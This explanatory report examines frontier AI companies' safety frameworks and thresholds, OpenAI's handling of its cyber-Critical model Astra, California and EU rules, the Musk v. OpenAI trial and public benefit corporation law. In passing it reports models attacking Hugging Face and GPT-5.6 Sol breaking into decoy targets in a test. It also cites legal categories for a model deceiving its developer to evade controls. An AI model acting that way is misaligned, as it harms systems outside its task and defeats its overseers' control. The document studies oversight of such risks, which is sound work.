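| What follows? | Safeguards before release at High; at Critical, a halt until a standard exists | Planned protections and a published risk report; delay only in some competitive situations | Safeguards and review before outside release, and before some internal uses |

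The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are the most relevant to superintelligence, because a model that can build its own successor could reach it quickly. They also contain the most numbers. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the normal rate of progress, if the increase is plausibly due to automation, or at models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. Google sets its threshold at a "substantial" acceleration, or at models that could replace any one of its AI research teams.

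If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would cross Anthropic's numerical threshold but not OpenAI's. Google would have to decide whether tripling was substantial. The comparison is inexact because the companies measure progress differently.

Anthropic explains its own measure with an example. If the effective computing power behind its models normally grew ninefold in a year, then doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one:

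9 × 9 = 81

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is crossed only if progress actually accelerates. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI exactly made up the difference, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the existing trend might continue. It acknowledged that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". That seems right, since nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI.

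### The Astra case

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1 the company had concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI had never put a model at that level before.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

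Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included these flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

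A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI, to its credit, seems to have applied its threshold cautiously. But another company could have concluded from the same results that its model did not meet the threshold.

The framework's main instruction at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had specified safeguards and controls only for the High level. It expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level.

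OpenAI slowed model development but did not stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while smaller ones went ahead. It restarted the large run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

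It is hard to tell how much of this the framework caused, because OpenAI says the two-week pause followed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Still, OpenAI reported that the precautions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also limited customers' access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

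Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards when it described them in August and September, since the framework has no rule about where they must appear. It could also argue that the duty to halt began only on September 1, when it made the formal finding, and that the safeguards were ready by then. The second argument is weaker, because the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical.

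On a stricter reading, OpenAI needed a written standard that a later model could fail, and should have stopped development until it had one. Instead, it published mostly a description of the measures it had chosen for Astra. Not For Private Gain takes roughly this view, objecting that the safeguards "are being improvised at the moment of need" and that the framework is being revised after a serious incident instead of before one. The stricter reading better fits the purpose of a framework, because a company that writes the standard while its model is waiting for release has a strong incentive to write one that the model meets.

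OpenAI published some results that outsiders can compare over time. In its tests of whether models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also ran a trial inspired by the Hugging Face attack, with decoy targets that a model could break into instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

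But no published pass mark says whether 91.5 percent is enough. If an attacker made ten attempts, and each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59, or about 59 percent

The real chance of a harmful result should be lower, because OpenAI also has monitors that can block a reply or ban a user, and a second attempt very similar to the first will often fail for the same reason. Still, the framework calls for each safeguard to meet a minimum effectiveness, and OpenAI could publish those minimums alongside the results.

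A rule OpenAI announced in August comes closer to the standard for lead in water. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies a trigger, a time limit, a decision-maker and a consequence, but only OpenAI can see the alerts.

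OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework. It then released Astra, and on November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. It is not clear that OpenAI has published the revised framework. The April 2025 version was still in force when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September. By then it was 17 months old, although OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year.

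### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise than OpenAI's, and it applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund call this a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

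In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of its competitors, from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. Its promise to delay development covers two situations:

- Anthropic has a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.
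- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused alone, companies with weaker protections would set the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The argument is reasonable, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is not worth much. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023.

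In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the change abandons several commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Karnofsky joined the company after it made those commitments. Outsiders had relied on the old policy, and some say Anthropic employees told them it was binding.

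Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for automated research, and that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic was therefore losing confidence in its measurements at about the time they were most likely to constrain it. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which is true of any company and gives outsiders nothing to check.

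The two conditions for a delay are hard to meet when several companies are closely matched. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. If it does, OpenAI and Google will probably be too close behind for Anthropic to have clear evidence of a lead. A single careless competitor would prevent the other condition from being met. OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment has a similar gap.

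OpenAI and Google also take competitors' releases into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than that company, and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Google may count a release as less risky if similar models with weak protections are already available. Each decision can make sense by itself, but together such decisions allow the least careful company to lower the standard for everyone.

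The new policy does make Anthropic explain itself more. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months on its released models and its most dangerous internal ones, and say why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as risky. At least 200 employees get the full report, so a serious omission would be hard to hide from staff.

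The policy also gives the LTBT powers beyond electing directors. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and they must approve the reviewers. If Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the trust and the board must both approve the report, which gives the trustees something close to a veto over a model. But the board can remove this power by changing the policy, and it must consult the trustees before doing so but doesn't need their consent.

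### The law behind the frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned part of this voluntary system into a legal duty. Developers large enough to fall under it must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Unlike Anthropic and Google, California's legislators put numbers on the worst outcome. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

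- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escape the control of its developer or user

This bar is far lower than OpenAI's. If "thousands" of victims means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the differences are:

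2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 times as many people

$200 billion ÷ $1 billion = 200 times as much money

SB 53 does not forbid a company to release a model that poses such a risk. The law defines the harm but leaves companies mostly free to choose the tests and set the thresholds. They must explain how they decide whether a model could pose such a risk and what they do to reduce it.

A company can also weaken its framework legally. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic earns that much about every eight minutes:

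$17 billion ÷ (92 days × 1,440 minutes) ≈ $128,000 a minute

A company may well care more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and it requires companies to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Most of the incidents it lists involve actual death or injury. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This may be the only category that could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

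The European Union's AI Act, which carries much larger fines, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which it defines without numbers. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and go ahead only if their model stays within that level. The code covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

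Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum would be about $2 billion:

0.03 × 4 × $17 billion ≈ $2 billion

Neither California nor the Commission seems to have announced a penalty under these rules by early December 2026. The best-known accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. Critics claimed that the release broke California's law because OpenAI had not followed its Preparedness Framework, which they read as requiring safeguards against a misaligned model as soon as cyber ability reached High. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

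### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI (2026) explained that its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, shows how the company's practices fit the California law and the European code. It said the Preparedness Framework would remain "the foundation" and include practices beyond what the law requires. Keeping two frameworks can be reasonable, because a regulator's categories differ from a company's and one document for both may serve neither well. For example, the new framework covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework.

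Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a "watered-down version" of its older Preparedness Framework. It reports that the newer framework lacks the rule about stopping development at the Critical level and mostly covers models released outside the company. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to work with outside testers in some cases, but in the newer one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". SB 53's penalties apply to the newer framework, so OpenAI could break its rule about halting development, the strongest in either framework, without necessarily breaking the law. Misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic danger would still be a legal risk, because SB 53 also prohibits that.

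Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, but Google does not appear to. The GovAI researcher thinks the separation is unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's choice. But Google's framework is the vaguest of the three, so it would be the hardest for a regulator to enforce. Any law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules has this problem, because the easiest way for a company to avoid a penalty is to write vague rules that are hard to break.

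### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders have a limited role in the frameworks. OpenAI will use outside evaluators if it decides a release deserves deeper testing and if good evaluators are available. Google may involve outside experts "as needed". The European code goes further and generally calls for independent evaluation, with exceptions such as when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

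Anthropic's rules are the most detailed. The company must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and publish their conclusions, including whether they disagree. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is a weakness. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

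All these reviewers mainly see what a company has prepared for them. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company for an outside body, could watch the tests as they happen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts inspectors at operating nuclear plants for the same reason. In the summer of 2026, such an assessor at OpenAI might have noticed that the monitors were not running on some of its tests, which a reader of its published framework could not have known.

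None of the three frameworks provides for embedded assessors yet, though Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to accept them. The assessors' value would depend on who pays them, whether they can publish their findings, and whether anyone has to act on those findings. NRC inspectors work for an agency that can shut a plant down, while an assessor who could only write to Anthropic's management would have about as much power as a well-informed employee.

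## Musk v. OpenAI: a mission taken to court

Unlike outside evaluators and embedded assessors, a judge can order a company to keep a promise. Elon Musk asked for such an order against OpenAI in 2024. His case seems to be the first to reach trial over whether a leading AI company had abandoned its founding mission. The trial ended in May 2026 without settling that question.

### A "founding agreement" with no document

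Musk first sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in February 2024. He alleged that he, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had made a "founding agreement" that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, and publish its technology unless safety required otherwise. No document had that title, so Musk pieced the agreement together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. He also asked the court to declare that GPT-4 counted as AGI, which would have required a judge to apply a term whose meaning researchers still dispute. OpenAI denied that there was any agreement. Musk withdrew the case in June without giving a reason, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

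Musk sued again on August 5, 2024, this time in federal court. By November his complaint had grown to 26 claims, many of them about competition, and Microsoft was among the defendants.

To win on a contract claim, Musk had to show that both sides had agreed to terms definite enough for a court to tell whether OpenAI had broken them. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer said the relationship between Musk and Altman was "built on trust" at the time. The judge replied that this "is just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake," according to Fortune (2025).

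Musk asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company while the case went on. The judge refused on March 4, 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she wrote that apart from a series of emails "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists".

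Courts can also infer a contract from what people wrote and did. Musk made that argument, but in October 2025 the judge required him to narrow his claims, and he dropped it in favour of an unjust enrichment claim. The jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI's founders had made a contract.

### Whether Musk's gifts created a trust

Musk's main claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning property that the law requires to be used for a stated charitable purpose. He had to show that he intended to create a trust, that it held property, and that it had a charitable purpose, but he didn't need a signed agreement. The property was about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent.

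In March 2025 the judge denied Musk an injunction because she considered his chance of winning "a toss-up", but her ruling was fairly encouraging for him. In June 2015 Altman had emailed him proposing a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk had answered "Agree on all". The judge called their emails "highly suggestive" but thought it "debatable" whether they amounted to a contract or a trust. There was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took her to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025).

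She also offered Musk an early trial. She reasoned that if a trust existed, the public had an interest in preventing a breach, because donors had taken tax deductions for money that might now finance a business. In April 2025 she split the case in two and put the claims about OpenAI's charitable mission first.

OpenAI tried to end those claims before trial by arguing that Musk had no right to bring them. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, and OpenAI argued that a donor still could not. The judge disagreed in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued on January 15, 2026. She relied partly on a California case in which a court let a donor sue when UCLA didn't appoint a qualified person to the chair in heart and chest surgery that the donor had endowed.

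Much of Musk's money had also reached OpenAI through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a charity where the donor gives up ownership of the money, takes an immediate tax deduction, and later recommends where the money should go. OpenAI argued that when Musk gave up ownership, he also gave up his right to sue. The judge thought that accepting this argument would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts".

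This part of her ruling lets large donors, not only the attorney general, sue over a charity's purpose, so it may matter beyond Musk's case, though other courts don't have to follow it.

### Specific enough?

A gift to a charity can create a trust only if it is for a specific purpose rather than the charity's general purposes. OpenAI argued that Musk had given to support its general work. Musk answered that he had given on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, neither of which mentions safety.

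The judge probably came closer here than any other court has to deciding whether an AI company's mission can bind it. She rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor whose gift already fits a charity's mission must attach further conditions to create a trust, writing that this was "not supported by caselaw". She added that the Third Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that California courts often follow, "permits broad charitable purposes". Her example was a gift to a hospital or university "to support medical research", which can create a trust even though such places do medical research anyway. A purpose as broad as Musk's could therefore be specific enough in law, but she found a "genuine dispute of material fact" about whether he had ever attached it to his money, and left that question to a jury.

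When she instructed the jury in May 2026, she gave a narrower example. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, she told jurors that a gift to a hospital for research "on a particular disease" might have a specific purpose, but a general gift to the hospital would not. The difference could have decided the case, because developing safe AI for humanity is about as specific as medical research but far less specific than research on leukaemia.

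By then Musk was describing his purpose more fully, as the safe, open-source development of AI for the benefit of humanity and not for anyone's enrichment. Adding safety made the purpose sound more specific, but it also gave him something harder to prove. Jurors could determine whether OpenAI had published its models or formed a for-profit company, but they would have needed a standard to decide whether it had stopped developing AI "safely", and the terms of the gift did not include one.

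### The claims that needed less wording, and one that needed more

A person is unjustly enriched if they receive a benefit and unfairly keep it at someone else's expense. A court can then treat the two sides as if they had made a contract. Musk did not have to prove an exact term, but his claim still depended on OpenAI having disregarded an understanding with him. A jury that thought he had given the money with no conditions would have had little reason to call the enrichment unjust.

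Fraud depends even less on precise wording, because a promise can be fraudulent if the speaker never meant to keep it. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he evidently meant a company that could pay investors.

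The judge thought a jury could take the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive. Musk's fraud claims survived her January ruling, but they were not among the claims the jury considered in May. Brockman's note shows that a commitment to remain a nonprofit was clear enough for him to see exactly what would make it a lie. A commitment to be safe is probably too vague for anyone to write a similar note about it.

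Musk's claim against Microsoft required the most proof. He had to show that Microsoft substantially helped OpenAI break its duty and that it actually knew, rather than vaguely suspected, that it was doing so. The promise therefore had to be clear to an outsider as well as to the people who made it.

Musk's best evidence was a 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott had just heard about Altman's commercial plans and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". In other internal documents, Microsoft discussed a later proposal to remove the nonprofit from formal control. The judge sent this claim against Microsoft to trial but dismissed Musk's two others.

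Microsoft argued in its defence that it had investigated before investing and found no special conditions on Musk's donations. OpenAI had also assured Microsoft, in each of their main agreements, that the deal would not breach any obligation to a third party. Such an assurance is fairly easy for an investor to believe when the mission statement is broad.

### What the founders meant by "safe"

The founders agreed in 2015 that "safety should be a first-class requirement", but the surviving messages contain little about what that meant. Altman promised Musk a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). A few weeks earlier, Musk had told him that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", but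 neither man seems to have asked how anyone would recognise that direction.

When they explained the danger, they mostly wrote about who would control AI. Musk told Altman in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April he wrote that they had created OpenAI so that AI's power would be widely distributed and no company or person would control it. Ten years later, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman told the jury that they had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person, however well-meaning, should control AGI.

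The founders' quarrel of 2017 was about safety in the sense of preventing one person from gaining far too much power, which is not quite what AI companies usually mean by "safe" today. A model could follow its makers' instructions perfectly, never leak and never harm a user, and still give one person that much power. The founders agreed that OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, and Musk wanted control of any for-profit company they set up to raise it. The others refused. He left the board in February 2018.

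Safety could also conflict with openness, one of the two conditions Musk said he had set. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange soon after Musk first sued. The exchange weakens his claim that open source was a firm condition. It doesn't justify everything OpenAI has kept secret since, because Sutskever's reason was safety, and a company may also keep secrets to make money.

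### How little the jury heard about safety

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. The jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days, including all four of the founders who had argued in 2017. Musk's expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly 50 years. He proposed to give four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
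- Without more investment and better understanding, it carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social harm.
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks.
- If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

OpenAI objected that Russell had no opinion on the company's safety practices. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the judge allowed his first three opinions anyway because they were relevant to Musk's argument about why a nonprofit mattered. She excluded the fourth because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of extinction, which Russell did not adopt as his own. According to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, she would not allow the word "extinction" at all.

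Her reason for excluding the estimates was sound, since an expert shouldn't pass on numbers he hasn't checked. As a result, jurors could hear about the dangers of AI in general, but not about the worst danger the founders had in mind. Even from Russell's full evidence, they would not have learned what OpenAI had to do to be safe.

Another of Musk's experts, David Schizer, testified that people who work for nonprofits customarily accept less than they could earn elsewhere because they understand that the mission is the goal. This was relevant to Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion.

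Law360 reports that both sides kept accusing each other of caring too little about safety, and that the judge repeatedly stopped them. When some jurors asked questions about AI safety, she did not let the lawyers respond. She said there might one day be a federal trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". She had good reason to keep the case narrow, because the breach Musk alleged was mainly commercial. But he also claimed that his gift was for developing AI safely, and the jury could hardly have judged that part of its purpose without evidence about safety.

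The judge also excluded evidence that the California and Delaware attorneys general had decided not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's witnesses could say that negotiations had taken place but not how they ended. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have questioned them about their reasons.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk gave his money without conditions and that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They pointed out that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and had suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". They said he sued because his former colleagues had succeeded without him and he now had a competing company, xAI.

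The judge let the defense question Musk about xAI because it bore on his credibility and financial interests. Outside the jury's hearing, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was warning about a for-profit AI company while building one. In February 2025 he had led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. None of this shows that OpenAI kept its promise, because a donor with selfish motives can still have been misled.

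OpenAI's other main argument was that the nonprofit had done extremely well. Its stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, which made it one of the richest charities in the world. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit arm to a museum shop that had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's argument is very strong if the mission is to have resources for good causes, but much weaker if the mission is to keep control of a dangerous technology away from people who profit from it, because no payment to the charity would make up for losing that control.

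### A verdict about dates

The statute of limitations restricts how long someone has to sue. In this case, that period began when Musk knew, or should have known, that he had a claim.

| Claim | Time allowed | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Two years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Three years | November 14, 2021 |

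OpenAI and Microsoft could point to plenty of early evidence. Musk testified before the trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk argued that the real breach came in January 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion on much better terms. He also said that OpenAI had told him too little earlier. Altman's March 2019 message described investors who "should never expect a profit". There is no evidence that Altman told Musk that the cap on their profits was above $250 billion, or that OpenAI was moving nearly all its staff and intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

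On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had been filed too late. They answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision was the judge's. She immediately adopted the jury's finding and dismissed both claims, along with the claim against Microsoft, which depended on them. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

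Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, what its purpose was, or whether OpenAI had breached it. The finding doesn't imply a breach before 2021, because jurors could have thought that Musk knew by then about everything he later complained of and that none of it was wrong.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, said the decision was "a substantive one" and that Musk had held back his claims so he could use them as a weapon against a competitor. Savitt is right that time limits serve a purpose, since memories fade and investors rely on what they believe is settled. But the jury did not have to decide why Musk waited, and it never reached OpenAI's separate defence about Musk's conduct.

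If Musk had won, the judge would have chosen the remedy. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the for-profit company to be dismantled, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The hearing on remedies had already begun when the verdict arrived. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, was explaining how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, or about 3,500 times what Musk gave:

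$134 billion ÷ $38 million ≈ 3,500

These remedies would have changed who ran OpenAI and who received its profits, but none would have given its new managers a definition of a safe model.

Musk said he would appeal. He may find it difficult, because appeal courts rarely overturn a finding of fact, and the date on which he should have known is largely a question of fact. The judge hinted as much, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk may also have to wait, because a party normally cannot appeal until there is a final judgment on the whole case, and his competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still waiting for the second half. Molo planned to ask permission to appeal sooner. In July the judge made an order that could allow the competition claims to go forward (Swift and Wilts, 2026). By early December there seem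 to have been no reports of a final judgment on the whole case or a ruling on appeal.

### What the case leaves open about vague missions

Musk's defeat does not show that courts won't enforce a broad mission, because he did not lose on the ground that the founders' words were too vague. The judge had two chances to rule that they were and did not, and in January 2026 she rejected OpenAI's main argument for that view. A donor with the same emails who had sued in 2020 might well have got a ruling on the mission itself.

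But her rulings before the trial are not strong evidence that a court would enforce one. To deny OpenAI's request for summary judgment, she only had to find that a reasonable jury could side with Musk if it read the disputed evidence in his favour. Musk also had better evidence than most donors to a charity would have, because he was a co-founder, had negotiated with the other founders by email and later obtained a private notebook in which one of them worried about lying. And the terms he relied on, staying a nonprofit and publishing the technology, were much more concrete than "safe".

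Vagueness may still have hurt Musk indirectly, by making it hard to say when the breach happened. OpenAI changed in stages, and at each stage it could say that the nonprofit remained in charge and the mission still came first. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI would presumably have told the court that nothing had gone wrong yet. A written promise never to create a for-profit arm would have avoided this problem, because everyone could have dated the breach to March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit arm.

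A donor who relied on a promise of safety would have even more trouble with the deadline for suing, because outsiders might not learn for years that a company had skipped a test. The limitations period normally starts only when the donor should have discovered the breach, which helps somewhat. But if the promise never specified any tests, the donor would struggle to show that skipping one was a breach.

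## What stockholders and consumers can sue over

Musk sued OpenAI as a donor, which few people can do. Stockholders can argue that the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) neglected its public benefit, or that a company misled investors about safety. Consumers can sue over misleading claims about a product, and state attorneys general can do so on their behalf.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

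Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance profit, the people the company affects and its public benefit only if they own at least 2 percent of the company's shares between them. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough whenever that is less than 2 percent. For a listed company worth $1 trillion, the two figures are:

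2 percent of $1 trillion = $20 billion

$2 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0002 percent

Listing therefore makes the minimum holding 10,000 times smaller for a company of that size. At the price on Anthropic's second day of trading, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares, which a small fund could afford. According to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI was still unlisted in June 2026 and was valued at $852 billion. Anyone suing its directors then would have needed about $17 billion of its stock.

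Open Casebook notes that stockholders need no such minimum shareholding to sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation. Delaware therefore makes it harder to sue directors over a public benefit than over ordinary mismanagement.

The stockholders who can sue may not want to, because most investors would gain from less caution. OpenAI's nonprofit is an exception, and its stake is well above the minimum required to sue. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds only one share, so it apparently could not sue by itself.

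A stockholder who meets the minimum must also overcome section 365, which protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not wholly unreasonable. Owning a lot of the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If a director has no conflict, a court deciding whether the director must personally pay damages can't treat a failure to balance the three interests as bad faith, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

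### The first test in court

Courts had rarely considered these rules until July 2026, when a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on a dispute at a student lender. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) identifies the ruling as that court's first on PBCs.

MPower Financing, which lends to international students, was short of cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would also turn nearly $109 million of its debt into stock, raising their combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. A committee of three independent directors agreed. Holders of more than half the stock had asked for a vote but did not get one. The stockholders who sued owned nearly 30 percent, so they met the minimum in section 367.

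Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must normally seek the best price for stockholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to, because the law requires them to weigh other interests as well. He dismissed the case but left open whether a court should examine such a sale more closely than an everyday business decision.

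Cook compared section 365's exception for wholly unreasonable decisions to the rule against corporate waste. To break that rule, a company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". A company that earned billions by releasing a dangerous model would have received a great deal, so a stockholder could hardly ever win on this ground.

The requirement that directors be informed is a more promising basis for a suit. Cook reasoned that stockholders who say a PBC's directors did too little to inform themselves must address all three interests, and MPower's stockholders had complained only about the search for a better deal. A stockholder in an AI company could allege that the board approved a model without seeing its safety results. But the stockholder might have to prove something close to recklessness, and a board that read the results and approved the model anyway would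 probably be protected. The stockholder would also need evidence. Cook noted that MPower's stockholders could have asked to inspect the company's records before suing but didn't.

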